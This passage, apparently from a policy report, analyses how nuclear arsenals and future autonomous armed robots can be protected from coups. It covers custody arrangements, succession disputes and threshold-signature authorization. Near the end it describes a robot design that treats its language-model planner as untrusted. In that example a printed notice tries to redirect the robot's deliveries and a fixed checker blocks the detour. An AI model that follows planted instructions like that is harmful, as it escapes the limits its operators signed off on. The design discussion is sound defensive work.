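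Holding the weapons also gives a faction time to try to bypass the lock. When the Soviet Union broke up, many of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, but the launch codes were in Moscow. Tertrais notes that Ukraine ordered a study of whether it could bypass the codes. Ukraine was a large state with its own scientists, and no army was coming to retake the weapons. Mutineers in a besieged depot would have far less time and expertise, but if their coup succeeded, they would soon have the resources of a state.

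A lock that only delays a thief is therefore much less useful once a coup has succeeded, because no loyal force is left to recover the weapon. The United States might still have come for its bombs at Incirlik, but probably nobody outside the country would come for a government's own armed robots. Bypassing a robot's lock would also be more rewarding, because robots of the same model would probably share a design, so a method that worked on one might unlock them all.

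Finally, possessing a nuclear weapon brings prestige, which can matter a great deal when soldiers are guessing who will win. Billaud thought Challe probably made his request to Thiry to show that he controlled the Sahara. News that the rebels had the bomb might have won over some undecided officers, just as de Gaulle hoped a successful test would discourage them. The generals may not have thought in these terms. Salan and Jouhaud had opposed the French nuclear programme, and Zeller's grandson told Tertrais that nuclear blackmail did not fit the four men's way of thinking.

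The Turkish plotters had more use for ordinary weapons than for nuclear ones. They bombed the parliament with F-16s, and they did not need a code from anyone outside the plot to use the aircraft or the fuel from Incirlik.

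## Pakistan's separated components and army custody

A state can keep a nuclear weapon away from a faction by storing it in pieces. If the fissile core, the rest of the warhead and the missile are in different places under different guards, several groups must cooperate to assemble a weapon. Pakistan is the nuclear state best known for this method, but its army, which took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, controls most of the pieces.

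### A weapon in several pieces

Physical separation is similar to split knowledge, except that people hold separate components instead of parts of a code. Plotters can share half a code by telephone, but to unite a core with its warhead they need a vehicle, a clear road and technicians who know how to fit it. That takes time, and loyal troops may notice. A thief who has only the casing also can't get a working weapon by bypassing a lock, because he lacks the core, which is the hardest part to make.

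The drawback of separating components is that any custodian can prevent a launch, even unintentionally, as when an enemy has bombed the road from their site. If each of four sites independently had a 95 percent chance of delivering its part in time, all four would succeed only about 81 percent of the time. A separately stored core is also a tempting target for thieves. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, counts about 20 well-documented thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials used to make cores, and none of a complete weapon.

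China has gone further than most states in dividing custody. Gregory Giles, a defence analyst, describes its system in the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, drawing on research by Mark Stokes. After Red Guards tried to take over nuclear facilities in the 1960s, China centralized its warheads in an underground complex run by a unit called 22 Base. The unit lends small numbers of warheads to the missile regiments. Until 1979, 22 Base belonged to a different organization from the missile force. The arrangement makes China more vulnerable to a disarming first strike, so its leaders keep the warheads' locations secret.

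### The official account

In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. They quote Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the country's National Defence Complex, who said in 2013 that each warhead is stored in three or four parts at three or four locations and "assembled only at the eleventh hour". His statement is unusually specific, but it is the word of one former official. Kristensen and colleagues note that most such details come from retired officials speaking for themselves, and they have less confidence in their estimates for Pakistan than for most other nuclear states.

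The evidence on coded locks is even weaker. General Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal, from its creation in December 1998. According to DNA's *The man who secures Pak nukes*, an Italian arms-control group reported him as saying that the weapons had no permissive action links and did not need them, because Pakistan kept the components apart. Pakistani officials later spoke of code locks made in Pakistan. Both statements could be true if they describe different years. In 2012 Mubarakmand claimed that he could leave a nuclear weapon on the road for ten months and nobody could use it, but outsiders cannot check this.

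Accounts of the personnel rules also differ. Pakistani planners have described two-person rules at some points in the chain of command and three-person rules at others. Some sources report two separate codes, one civilian and one military. If so, the civilian code may be the only part of a weapon outside military hands, which would matter a great deal in a coup. Other accounts mention only that three people must be present when someone enters the arming code, and do not suggest that any of them is a civilian.

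Even basic facts can be hard to establish. During the fighting with India in May 2025, the prime minister reportedly convened the National Command Authority, the committee in charge of nuclear weapons. The defence minister first played the meeting down, then said it had never happened.

### Who holds the pieces

Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, gives the fullest description of the system before the recent changes. Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked in the nuclear organization. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which also includes the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior. The military members were the heads of the army, navy and air force and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, a fourth officer who coordinated the three services. The Authority was supposed to decide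 by consensus, which in principle gave both civilians and soldiers a veto.

The Strategic Plans Division is the committee's secretariat, but it also plans operations, develops and stores weapons, controls the movement of nuclear forces and passes on any decision to use them. An army lieutenant general led it. Its security division, which had about 20,000 troops by 2013, guards the warheads, while the army, navy and air force each train with their own missiles or aircraft. This keeps warheads and delivery vehicles under separate custody in peacetime. But the chairman of the joint chiefs had operational control of the delivery forces and authority over the Strategic Plans Division, so one officer already had authority over both.

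The law also allowed civilian control to shrink quickly. A 2007 ordinance let the committee's chairman, who was then the president, delegate any or all of the authority's powers to the general running the Strategic Plans Division.

### From the president's office to army headquarters

Pakistan's nuclear programme has survived several abrupt changes of government. On 17 August 1988 an air crash killed General Zia-ul-Haq, who was both president and army chief, along with the chairman of the joint chiefs and other senior officers. By then Pakistan had enough fissile material to assemble a few devices at short notice. Zia's deputy in the army, General Mirza Aslam Beg, had taken a different plane. He could have declared martial law, but he let the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, become acting president as the constitution required. Ishaq Khan had worked on the nuclear programme since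 the 1970s and kept its secret files for the next five years.

The prime ministers of those years had much less access. Benazir Bhutto, who took office in late 1988, said she was kept uninformed. Beg denied this and said the programme's leading scientists had briefed her fully. In June 1989 she accepted a briefing on Pakistan's programme from the director of the CIA, after which the president and Beg stopped trusting her. Giles points out that this loss of trust cannot explain why she had not been allowed into the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta before the briefing.

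In July 1993 the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, pressed both the president and the prime minister to resign after a long power struggle. Before leaving, President Ishaq Khan handed the nuclear files to Waheed because he did not trust the interim government. Feroz Khan thinks the president was right to choose the army, the country's most stable institution. This was a sensible way to keep the files safe, but it also gave them to the institution best able to carry out a coup.

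That coup came in October 1999, when the army overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif after he tried to replace its chief, General Pervez Musharraf. Six months earlier, Musharraf had proposed the National Command Authority to Sharif, who approved it in principle but sent it to his foreign minister for study because he feared that the army would gain too much influence. Musharraf set up the authority after the coup. The coup did not change who had custody of the weapons, because the military already had it. When civilians returned to power in 2008, they kept the system, and parliament wrote it into law in 2010.

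### Was the danger exaggerated?

In his chapter of the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, Feroz Khan argues that Pakistan never came close to losing control of its weapons. Politicians who agreed on little else all wanted a nuclear deterrent, so none of them had a reason to disrupt the programme. In 1988 and 1993, when control could have lapsed, an experienced official or the army took over at once. Pakistan also did not deploy nuclear weapons during its ten-month military standoff with India in 2001 and 2002. Khan served in the nuclear organization from November 1993, so he knows more than most outside critics but is also defending a system he helped to run.

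Other contributors to the collection are less reassured. Giles thinks the arrangements in 1988 and 1993 look more like a default than a plan. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan suggest asking, after any close call, whether design or good luck prevented a disaster. By that test, luck played a large part in 1988, because Beg happened to be on another plane and the next man in line for the presidency knew the programme well.

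The critics' strongest evidence concerns technology rather than weapons. A. Q. Khan, who ran the enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Feroz Khan blames the divided oversight that existed before the army took full control. But Iran told international inspectors that its dealings with A. Q. Khan's network began in 1987, when a general ruled Pakistan, and continued until at least 1995, two years after army headquarters received the files. Either some officers knew about the sales or the army's control was much looser than it appeared.

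There is also evidence of disloyalty among people with weapons. In 1995 the army arrested 40 officers over a coup plot whose leader had alleged links to Islamist groups. In 2011 a bodyguard assigned to the governor of Punjab killed him. Bunn also cites the attacks on army headquarters in Rawalpindi and the Mehran naval base, where the attackers apparently had inside help.

Feroz Khan is probably right that nobody came close to seizing a weapon during these changes of government. But the army stayed united through all of them, so we can learn very little from them about what would happen if it split.

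### The pressure to assemble

Separation works best in peacetime. Pakistan developed the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile, to deter a quick Indian invasion, which Kidwai expected to involve eight or nine brigades attacking within two to four days. To stop such an attack, the missile and its warhead have to be near the front, so Pakistan would have to bring them together early in a crisis.

Feroz Khan expects short-range weapons to leave their garrisons in a crisis so that an enemy cannot destroy them there, and accepts that they would be less secure in the field than in storage. Sagan calls this form of the always/never problem the vulnerability/invulnerability paradox. Pauly and Sagan also warn that battlefield weapons create pressure to let lower commanders decide when to fire. One unit might then have the missile, the assembled warhead and the authority to launch.

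The war of May 2025 gave Pakistani planners a new reason to disperse early. According to Kristensen and colleagues, later repair contracts showed damage at several air bases and at the Sargodha complex, in and around the Kirana Hills, which are historically associated with the nuclear programme. Local videos suggested at least one explosion in the hills. India denied targeting the hills.

Moving the components is risky. American journalists reported in 2011 that Pakistan had transported nuclear materials in unmarked civilian vans with hardly any protection, to hide them from the United States. A large escort would have protected them better from thieves but been easier for a satellite to spot.

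Keeping components separate is even harder on a submarine on alert, which cannot return to port for a core when war begins and so has to carry everything it needs to fire. The navy could put a separate custody team on board, but the team would be confined with the crew and under the captain's command. In practice, the remaining safeguards would be the crew's procedures and any lock on the weapon. Pakistan's sea-based force is still in its early stages, so this is mostly a problem for the future.

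### The amendment of November 2025

In November 2025 Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs. It gave the army chief, currently Field Marshal Asim Munir, the new post of chief of defence forces, which ranks above the heads of the navy and air force. It also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces.

The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) requires the prime minister to appoint the new commander from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation. The term is three years. The prime minister can extend it, again on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the decision.

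The government left the post empty for eight months, then promoted General Aamer Raza, the army's chief of general staff, to fill it in July 2026. Aaj News' *Gen Aamer Raza assumes command of National Strategic Command* (2026) reports that he took up the post in a ceremony at army headquarters and afterwards called on Munir.

Both houses passed two more laws on 20 August 2026. The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026) reports that the government had added them to the agenda as a supplementary item. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gives the army chief every role that the nuclear law had given to the chairman of the joint chiefs, and adds the new strategic commander to the committee. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the army chief operational command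 of all the armed forces and lets him retire or retain anyone in them except officers appointed under Article 243 of the constitution. That exception probably covers the strategic commander and the heads of the navy and air force, but not the officers who guard the warheads.

Analysts disagree about how much has changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that Munir gains full command of the Strategic Plans Division. A commentary in Asia Times argues that the fundamentals are the same, because the federal government still has constitutional command of the armed forces and the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. The prime minister's formal position does survive, and the army dominated nuclear policy long before 2025. But a commander recommended by the army chief has now replaced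 the senior officer who stood between the army chief and the weapons.

Munir would be hard to remove. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that parliament needs a two-thirds majority to dismiss a chief of defence forces, and that Munir has lifelong immunity from prosecution. He could stay until December 2035, according to a calculation in Dawn's *President appoints Field Marshal Munir as country’s first chief of defence forces*. It is still unclear how the Strategic Plans Division and the new command will divide their work, or which of them will guard the warheads.

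### A faction and a united army

A rebel corps commander who seized a nearby missile garrison in peacetime would have launchers but no warheads. To get a weapon, he would need to win over or defeat the guards at several other sites, then move the parts past loyal troops. Separation is a serious obstacle, and probably a better one than a lock, because he could torture a prisoner into revealing a code but would still have to capture the core itself. It would help far less if he rebelled during a war scare, after the army had sent assembled weapons to his units.

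Storing the weapons' parts at separate sites is a strong safeguard only if the site commanders decide independently, as the two officers of a launch crew must. If they all obey the army chief, he can have the weapons assembled whenever he wants, and adding more sites would make no difference. The same would be true of an army that stored its robots and their ammunition separately but put one general in charge of both.

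The civilians on the National Command Authority could refuse their consent, but they have no known way to keep the weapons' components apart. The reported civilian code would change this if it exists, if the army cannot replace it, and if its holder can safely refuse to use it. Without such a check, only one party's agreement matters, even though Pakistan has several custodians. Custodians are independent only if the commander they are meant to restrain cannot give them orders, replace them or end their careers. The laws of 2025 and 2026 give Pakistan's army chief most of these powers over the people who hold the weapons.

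## Who holds authority when the leader is incapacitated or disputed

The guards of Pakistan's nuclear weapons have little reason to wonder whose orders count, but officers in other countries have had to because their president was unconscious, seemed unstable, or had a rival who claimed the same office.

A valid credential is a code, card or terminal that the command system accepts. A legitimate holder is the person whom the law entitles to use it. Normally the legitimate holder has the valid credential. The argument that a succession dispute can separate them goes like this:

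1. A lock checks a credential. It cannot check whether the person using the credential still holds office.
2. An institution, such as a general staff or a defence ministry, issues the credential and can cancel it.
3. When people dispute who leads the state, that institution may itself be divided.
4. The lock will then either open for whoever has the credential or stay shut for everyone.

The first two steps are true of almost any lock. The third is a political claim that has come true less often than one might expect. The fourth leaves out the officers between the leader and the weapon, who have sometimes decided for themselves whose authority to recognize.

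### Washington, 30 March 1981

On 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan's car raced to a hospital, leaving behind the officer with the football, the briefcase that holds the war plans. Doctors then cut off Reagan's clothes, and he lost the card that would have identified him to the Pentagon. Burr (2025), a historian of the football, writes that the card turned up in a shoe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Briefcases* (2018) says hospital staff threw it in a trash can and the FBI recovered it, while the Sokolski and Tertrais collection says it disappeared into an FBI evidence bag. The card was still valid, but to use it, an FBI agent would have had to reach the Pentagon's command centre and pass as the president.

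Two other footballs were in use that afternoon. Vice President George Bush had one on his flight back from Texas, according to a press clipping in the Reagan Library's files that described the nuclear button as "right where it should be". But Bush was not acting president, and his aircraft had no secure voice link. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, sent for a spare from a White House closet. He told CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* that he kept it under his papers all afternoon.

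Allen also put a tape recorder on the table in the Situation Room, the White House crisis centre, and the Hoover Institution (2001) published extracts. At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, a senior aide, called from the hospital to say that in Bush's absence "the national command authority" rested with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, nevertheless told the room that "the helm is right here", in his chair, "constitutionally, until the vice president gets here". He then told reporters much the same and assured them that no alert measures were under way. Meanwhile Weinberger was sending bomber crews to wait in their aircraft, which would save three and a half to four minutes if they had to take off. When Haig objected, Weinberger answered that until Bush arrived "the command authority is what I have", and Haig told him to read the Constitution.

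Weinberger was relying on the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense. Haig cited the order of presidential succession but got it wrong, because the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate both come before the secretary of state. He later told CBS News that he had been talking about who was running the executive branch, not who would succeed Reagan. Nobody in the room settled whether Weinberger's authority included ordering a nuclear strike.

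The quarrel did little harm because the armed forces were not divided. As far as the tapes show, the generals took their instructions from Weinberger, and Haig did not try to instruct them. The legal gap was more serious, because Reagan remained the legitimate holder of authority while he was under anaesthetic. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, was drafting papers for a temporary transfer of power, and Safire (1983), in *Ignoring Section 4*, says he raised the matter with Haig and Bush's chief of staff at 4:30. The president's advisers decided against a transfer, according to Annenberg Classroom's *25th Amendment Almost Invoked After Reagan Shot*. Bush did not reach the White House until about 7:00.

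### Yeltsin's illnesses

A planned absence is much easier to handle. In November 1996, President Boris Yeltsin temporarily transferred his powers to Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin before heart surgery. Chernomyrdin also received the Cheget, the Russian nuclear briefcase. Tsypkin writes that Yeltsin's staff made a great public show of his taking it back as soon as he woke up. Yeltsin could hand over his powers and the briefcase together because he was conscious before the surgery and willing to give them up.

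A president's sudden illness would be harder to handle. In Russia, the prime minister is first in line to succeed the president but has no terminal of his own. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Russian expert Alexei Arbatov has warned of a crisis if a president suddenly collapsed. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would still have working terminals, but the prime minister would not have one until someone brought it to him.

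In the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, Tertrais writes that when Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, General Alexander Korzhakov, the head of his bodyguard, illegally took the Cheget terminal and said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Tertrais's only source is Peter Pry's *War Scare* (1999), so the story should be treated with caution. Even if it is true, Korzhakov was exaggerating. He would have needed the General Staff's command post to pass on an order, and its officers had no obvious reason to accept one from a bodyguard. But he could have kept the terminal from Prime Minister Chernomyrdin. A person with no legal claim who takes a credential may gain very little power to launch, but still be able to block the person who does have a claim.

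### One arsenal, several governments

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement declaring the Soviet Union dissolved. Yeltsin telephoned the American president with the news before Gorbachev had heard it, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2021). Gorbachev remained Soviet president and kept the Cheget, the nuclear command terminal, for another 17 days, until he resigned on 25 December and gave it to Yeltsin. The handover worked because Gorbachev did not contest it.

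It was less clear which states should control the weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also had nuclear weapons on their territory, and Yeltsin was to coordinate any use with their leaders over a special conference telephone. In the Sokolski and Tertrais collection, Sokov points out that the other three had no means of stopping him. Despite the political agreement among the four leaders, Yeltsin could order a launch alone because he held the equipment. Ukraine talked about installing a system to block his launch orders to missiles on its soil.

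The armed forces were dividing too. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, had inherited one of the other two terminals. He reported to several heads of state, which in Sokov's view meant he reported to none. In January 1992 a conference of officers demanded that the new states' leaders appear before it, and two, including Yeltsin, did. In February about half the officers of a bomber division at Uzin, in Ukraine, swore allegiance to Ukraine. In May the staff of two warhead stores at Ukrainian air bases did the same.

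This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument. Moscow still had the codes but no longer commanded the people guarding the bombs. Probably neither government could have used those weapons without the other's help, so in effect no one could unlock them, which was fortunate while the two governments argued.

Accounts of who held the terminals conflict. According to Tertrais, again citing Pry, the Russian defence minister, General Pavel Grachev, "abruptly took possession" of Shaposhnikov's Cheget in July 1993. Sokov writes that officials who answered only to Yeltsin had all the terminals by March 1992, more than a year earlier. If Pry is right, a minister of one state took a credential from the commander of a multinational force, and the other member states could not get it back.

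In September 1993 Russia had two men claiming to be president. Yeltsin had dissolved parliament by decree, the Constitutional Court ruled that the decree violated the constitution, and parliament declared the vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. Rutskoi had a serious legal claim, but Yeltsin kept the terminal and the top generals eventually backed him. In October armed supporters of parliament attacked the General Staff building, which housed the nuclear command centre, as Tertrais notes. They failed to take it, and even if they had succeeded, they would still have needed its officers to recognize Rutskoi.

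### Doubts about the president's judgement

A president can also be conscious and hold every credential, yet seem unfit to use them. In the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon was facing impeachment and drinking heavily. He reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone "and in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts that Senator Alan Cranston then warned Defense Secretary James Schlesinger about a "berserk president". Schlesinger allegedly told senior officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon, though historians still dispute whether he did.

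When Nixon resigned that August and flew to California, the football stayed with the military aides of his successor, Gerald Ford, according to Burr. Nixon left before his resignation took effect, so for part of the flight he was legally president but did not have the football.

The second case followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. As Vice President Mike Pence escaped the mob, an officer carrying his nuclear football followed him down a staircase. Two days later the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and asked what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in their book *Peril* (2021) that Milley then called in the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre, went over the launch procedure, and had each of them confirm that he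 had to be involved. In September, Milley told a Senate committee that he had only been reminding them of existing procedure. He said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health and had not tried to put himself in the chain of command.

Whether Milley overstepped his authority depends on what "involved" meant. He was doing his job if the officers only had to call him so that he could advise the president. But if they had to wait for his consent, he had given himself a veto, and by law the chairman of the Joint Chiefs commands no forces. Schlesinger's reported instruction was closer to a veto, since officers were to check with someone else before acting on a valid order. But Schlesinger was a civilian in the chain of command.

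Critics object that informal military checks weaken civilian control even when the officers mean well. Voters cannot remove a general who has privately decided that a president is unfit, and a president who does not know about the check cannot challenge it in court. The next general may use the same power against a president who is sane but unpopular with the armed forces. People who stage coups also tend to say the leader is unwell. The Soviet plotters of 1991 announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and officers who had accepted this would have believed they were protecting the state.

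In 1994 Yeltsin suggested to President Bill Clinton that both countries get rid of their nuclear briefcases. Clinton replied that the American one, known as the football, was an important symbol of civilian control of the military, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

The objection is right about the precedent, but if a valid code were always enough, nothing would restrain a president who really had lost his mind. A law could instead require the agreement of a designated civilian and set out how the president can appeal.

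### The 25th Amendment

The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, provides a legal procedure for when a president is incapacitated. Under section 3, a president who expects to be unable to govern can hand power to the vice president in writing and take it back the same way. This is the American equivalent of Yeltsin's arrangement with Chernomyrdin.

Section 4 deals with a president who cannot or will not step aside:

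1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing that the president is unable to govern. With 15 departments, that means eight of them. The vice president immediately becomes acting president.
2. The president can declare in writing that he is able to govern.
3. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to contradict him. If they do not, he resumes his powers.
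4. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session. The president returns unless two-thirds of both houses vote that he is unable.

Congress can also appoint another body to take the place of the department heads.

The dangerous interval is the four days in step 3. Most legal scholars think the vice president stays in charge during this time. But the text says the president "shall resume" his powers unless the others object in time, and a president could read this as allowing him to resume at once. He might then dismiss the department heads who had signed against him, and they would reply that he had no power to dismiss anyone. Both leaders would have a football, and the duty officer at the Pentagon might have to choose between them before any court could rule. If the dispute went to Congress, the process could last 27 days.

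An ordinary change of president avoids this problem because the law fixes the moment in advance, so nobody has to judge anyone's health or sanity. Wikipedia's *Nuclear football* says that the new president's card becomes active just after the oath at noon, and that an outgoing president who stays away, as Donald Trump did in 2021, keeps a working football until just before then. Somebody must still know whose card to activate, though. If two people had each taken an oath as the winner of a disputed election, the fixed time would determine only that the old card should stop working.

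### Rules for a disputed period

A state could choose among three rules for the time when authority is in doubt.

| Rule | Who gains | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: nobody can authorize anything | Anyone who wants the forces to do nothing | A faction starts a dispute in order to disarm the government |
| The last undisputed holder continues | The incumbent | The incumbent is unconscious, a prisoner or the person seizing power |
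| Authority passes to a named list | The next person on the list, and whoever can change the list | The next person created the vacancy |

Freezing the authority to launch a nuclear first strike has little downside, because few governments would need to order one during a constitutional crisis. Freezing retaliation would be very dangerous, because an enemy would know that the country could not respond for as long as 27 days. A freeze would also give plotters an incentive to make any plausible claim to office, since the claim alone would halt the government's armed robots.

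Letting the last undisputed holder keep authority removes the incentive to make a false claim, since the claim would change nothing. This rule would have preserved Gorbachev's formal authority in August 1991, though he had no telephone line to exercise it. The rule works worst in a self-coup. A leader who cancels an election was undisputed the day before, so he keeps control of the weapons during the dispute. A fixed expiry date on his authority limits the damage, provided he cannot extend his own term.

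A named list of successors keeps the forces usable when the leader is unconscious or dead, but in August 1991 it would have favoured Soviet Vice President Yanayev, whose fellow plotters had detained the president. The list must also be clear enough that two ministers cannot both think they are first in line, as Haig and Weinberger did.

The 25th Amendment combines two of these rules. On the usual reading, it gives power during the dispute to the vice president, who is first on the list of successors, then returns it to the incumbent unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress vote against him. A president can therefore win with the support of 34 of 100 senators, even if every member of the House opposes him. This bias towards the incumbent makes it hard for a vice president to use the amendment for a coup, but it also makes the amendment a poor defence against a self-coup by a president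 with a loyal minority in Congress.

All three rules need somebody to decide when a dispute has begun and when it has ended. Neither claimant can do this fairly. A legislature or constitutional court is a better choice, but Russia's court ruled against Yeltsin in 1993 and he kept the terminal anyway. To bind a force of machines, the court's decision would have to reach them as another authenticated message, so the judges would need their own key.

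## Multi-party cryptographic authorization for autonomous forces

A judge's key has no effect unless an armed machine can check whether the right people have approved its orders. Cryptographers developed the main tools for this decades ago. Companies that hold digital currency for customers use them to stop a single employee from emptying an account.

### Signing an order

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message but can't use that key to sign a new message. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

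*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots that use a language model to plan their actions, applies the standard test of a secure signature. An attacker who has obtained valid signatures on messages he chose must still be unable to sign a different one. Plotters who had recorded years of genuine orders would therefore be no closer to forging a new one. Chepuri and Srivastava sign each order in a fixed format rather than in ordinary prose, so that the same order always produces the same data.

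The simplest way to require approval from several people is to give each a private key and have the machine count valid signatures. The signatures also show who approved. But every machine must then store a list of approvers and a counting rule. The whole force would need updating whenever a minister changed, and anyone who could edit the list could choose the approvers. Secret sharing can remove the need for the machine to count signatures.

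### Sharing a secret among five people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of n key holders can authorize an order, and fewer cannot.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Each holder receives the value of the curve at one point.

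| Holder | Calculation | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 + 18 = 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 + 12 + 32 = 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 + 15 + 50 = 72 | 4 |

The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out the secret. Holders 1, 2 and 3 take three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 3·12 − 3·4 + 0 = 24, or 7 modulo 17. Other groups of three use different multipliers. For holders 1, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 13, 4 and 1, which give 13·12 + 4·0 + 1·4 = 160, also 7 modulo 17.

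If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they know that the secret is 24 plus holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If it were 10, for example, the secret would be 0. Because the dealer chose the curve at random, their two shares make no secret more likely than any other, so more computing power would not help them.

Shamir's method greatly improves on the split combinations of the early nuclear locks, where knowing one half made the other easier to guess. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number dozens of digits long, so nobody can guess the secret directly.

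### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing alone has a serious weakness when used for weapons. The holders must combine their shares to use the secret, and whoever controls the computer that combines them gets the whole secret and can act alone from then on.

A threshold signature avoids this. Each holder uses a share to compute a partial signature on a particular order, and a computer combines the partial signatures. As a toy example, suppose the signing key is the secret 7, the order is the number 5, and signing means multiplying them modulo 17. The correct signature is 35, which is 1 modulo 17. Holders 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their own share by 5 and get 9, 3 and 0. Combining these with the same multipliers as before gives 3·9 − 3·3 + 0 = 18, which is also 1 modulo 17, so the holders have produced the correct signature without anyone computing the key.

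The toy scheme is insecure because anyone who saw the signature could divide by 5 and recover the key. Real schemes use operations that are easy to perform but infeasible to reverse.

Some schemes produce one ordinary signature that passes the usual check, a property that *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) calls "native". The machine needs only one public key, and the message stays the same size, however many holders there are. A rebel who takes a robot apart finds nothing that would let him sign an order. By contrast, anyone who learns a PAL code can use it until technicians change it.

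The same work defines a strict standard for such systems, under which no participant, dealer or trusted component may have enough material to authorize alone at any time, including during setup. The dealer in the worked example fails this standard because he knew the secret before he divided it. Holders can instead generate the key jointly.

Some threshold schemes require machines to store secret information. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) presents one for drone fleets that take instructions from several control stations. The scheme's security does not depend on any problem being hard to compute, so faster computers cannot weaken it. But each drone must keep its checking data secret, and the signers typically use their key material only once. The security proof covers attackers who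 have corrupted up to half of the receiving machines. That is reasonable against thieves, but a mutinous division might hold more than half of a fleet. An ordinary public key therefore looks like the better choice for resisting a coup.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the holders would take far longer to read an order than the computers would take to process it. Wright and colleagues ran their scheme on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. In the slowest configuration, each signer needed about 0.2 seconds and each receiving machine about two seconds.

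### One order, step by step

Suppose a government wants forty armed robots to guard an airport for a day, and three of five key holders must approve.

1. A staff officer drafts the order in a fixed format. It names the force (forty serial numbers), the area (the airport and its access roads), the purpose (protecting the terminal) and the period (06:00 to 18:00 on a given date). It also states limits on the use of weapons and carries a unique order number.
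2. Each key holder reads the order on a separate device. Those who agree compute a partial signature, and those who object do nothing.
3. A computer combines three partial signatures. It can delay or lose the order but cannot forge one, because a bad combination fails the next check.
4. Each robot checks the signature against its stored public key. It then checks freshness, rejecting an order whose number it has already accepted or whose period has ended.
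5. Before each action, the robot compares what it is about to do with the limits in the order.
6. The robot logs the action. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who has kept a later fingerprint can detect a change to the earlier record.

Chepuri and Srivastava's design includes most of these elements, and its signed missions also state how many people must approve. The design treats the language model that plans the robot's actions as untrusted. The model can propose anything, but a separate program with fixed rules checks each proposal against the signed mission. In their example, a hospital robot is authorized to deliver medicine to nurse station 101 and sees a printed notice redirecting packages to station 103. The model may plan the detour, but the fixed program rejects it.

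Some limits are much easier to check than others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, compares a geographic limit with a ban on striking first. To obey the geographic limit, a weapon only has to determine its location. To obey the ban, it has to determine whether an attack has taken place, and both sides have reasons to deceive it. The purpose of the airport order raises a similar difficulty. A robot can detect that it is at the terminal, but it may not be able to determine whether it is protecting the people inside or holding them prisoner.

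The same difficulty affects a rule that Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers would deal with a domestic insurrection. A ban on all operation inside the country's borders would be fairly simple to build in, but their rule would let the weapons fight foreign invaders there. The weapons would then have to tell invaders from citizens, and plotters could try to mislabel their opponents.

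### What a valid signature proves

If the scheme is sound, the chance that fewer than three holders could produce a valid signature on a new order is negligible, but this guarantee covers only the signing of orders.

| Question | Does the signature settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did enough shares contribute? | Yes |
| Has anyone altered the order since? | Yes |
| Is the order new? | Only if the machine remembers old order numbers and its clock is right |
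| Did the holders read the text that they signed? | Only if their devices displayed it correctly |
| Did they approve freely? | No |
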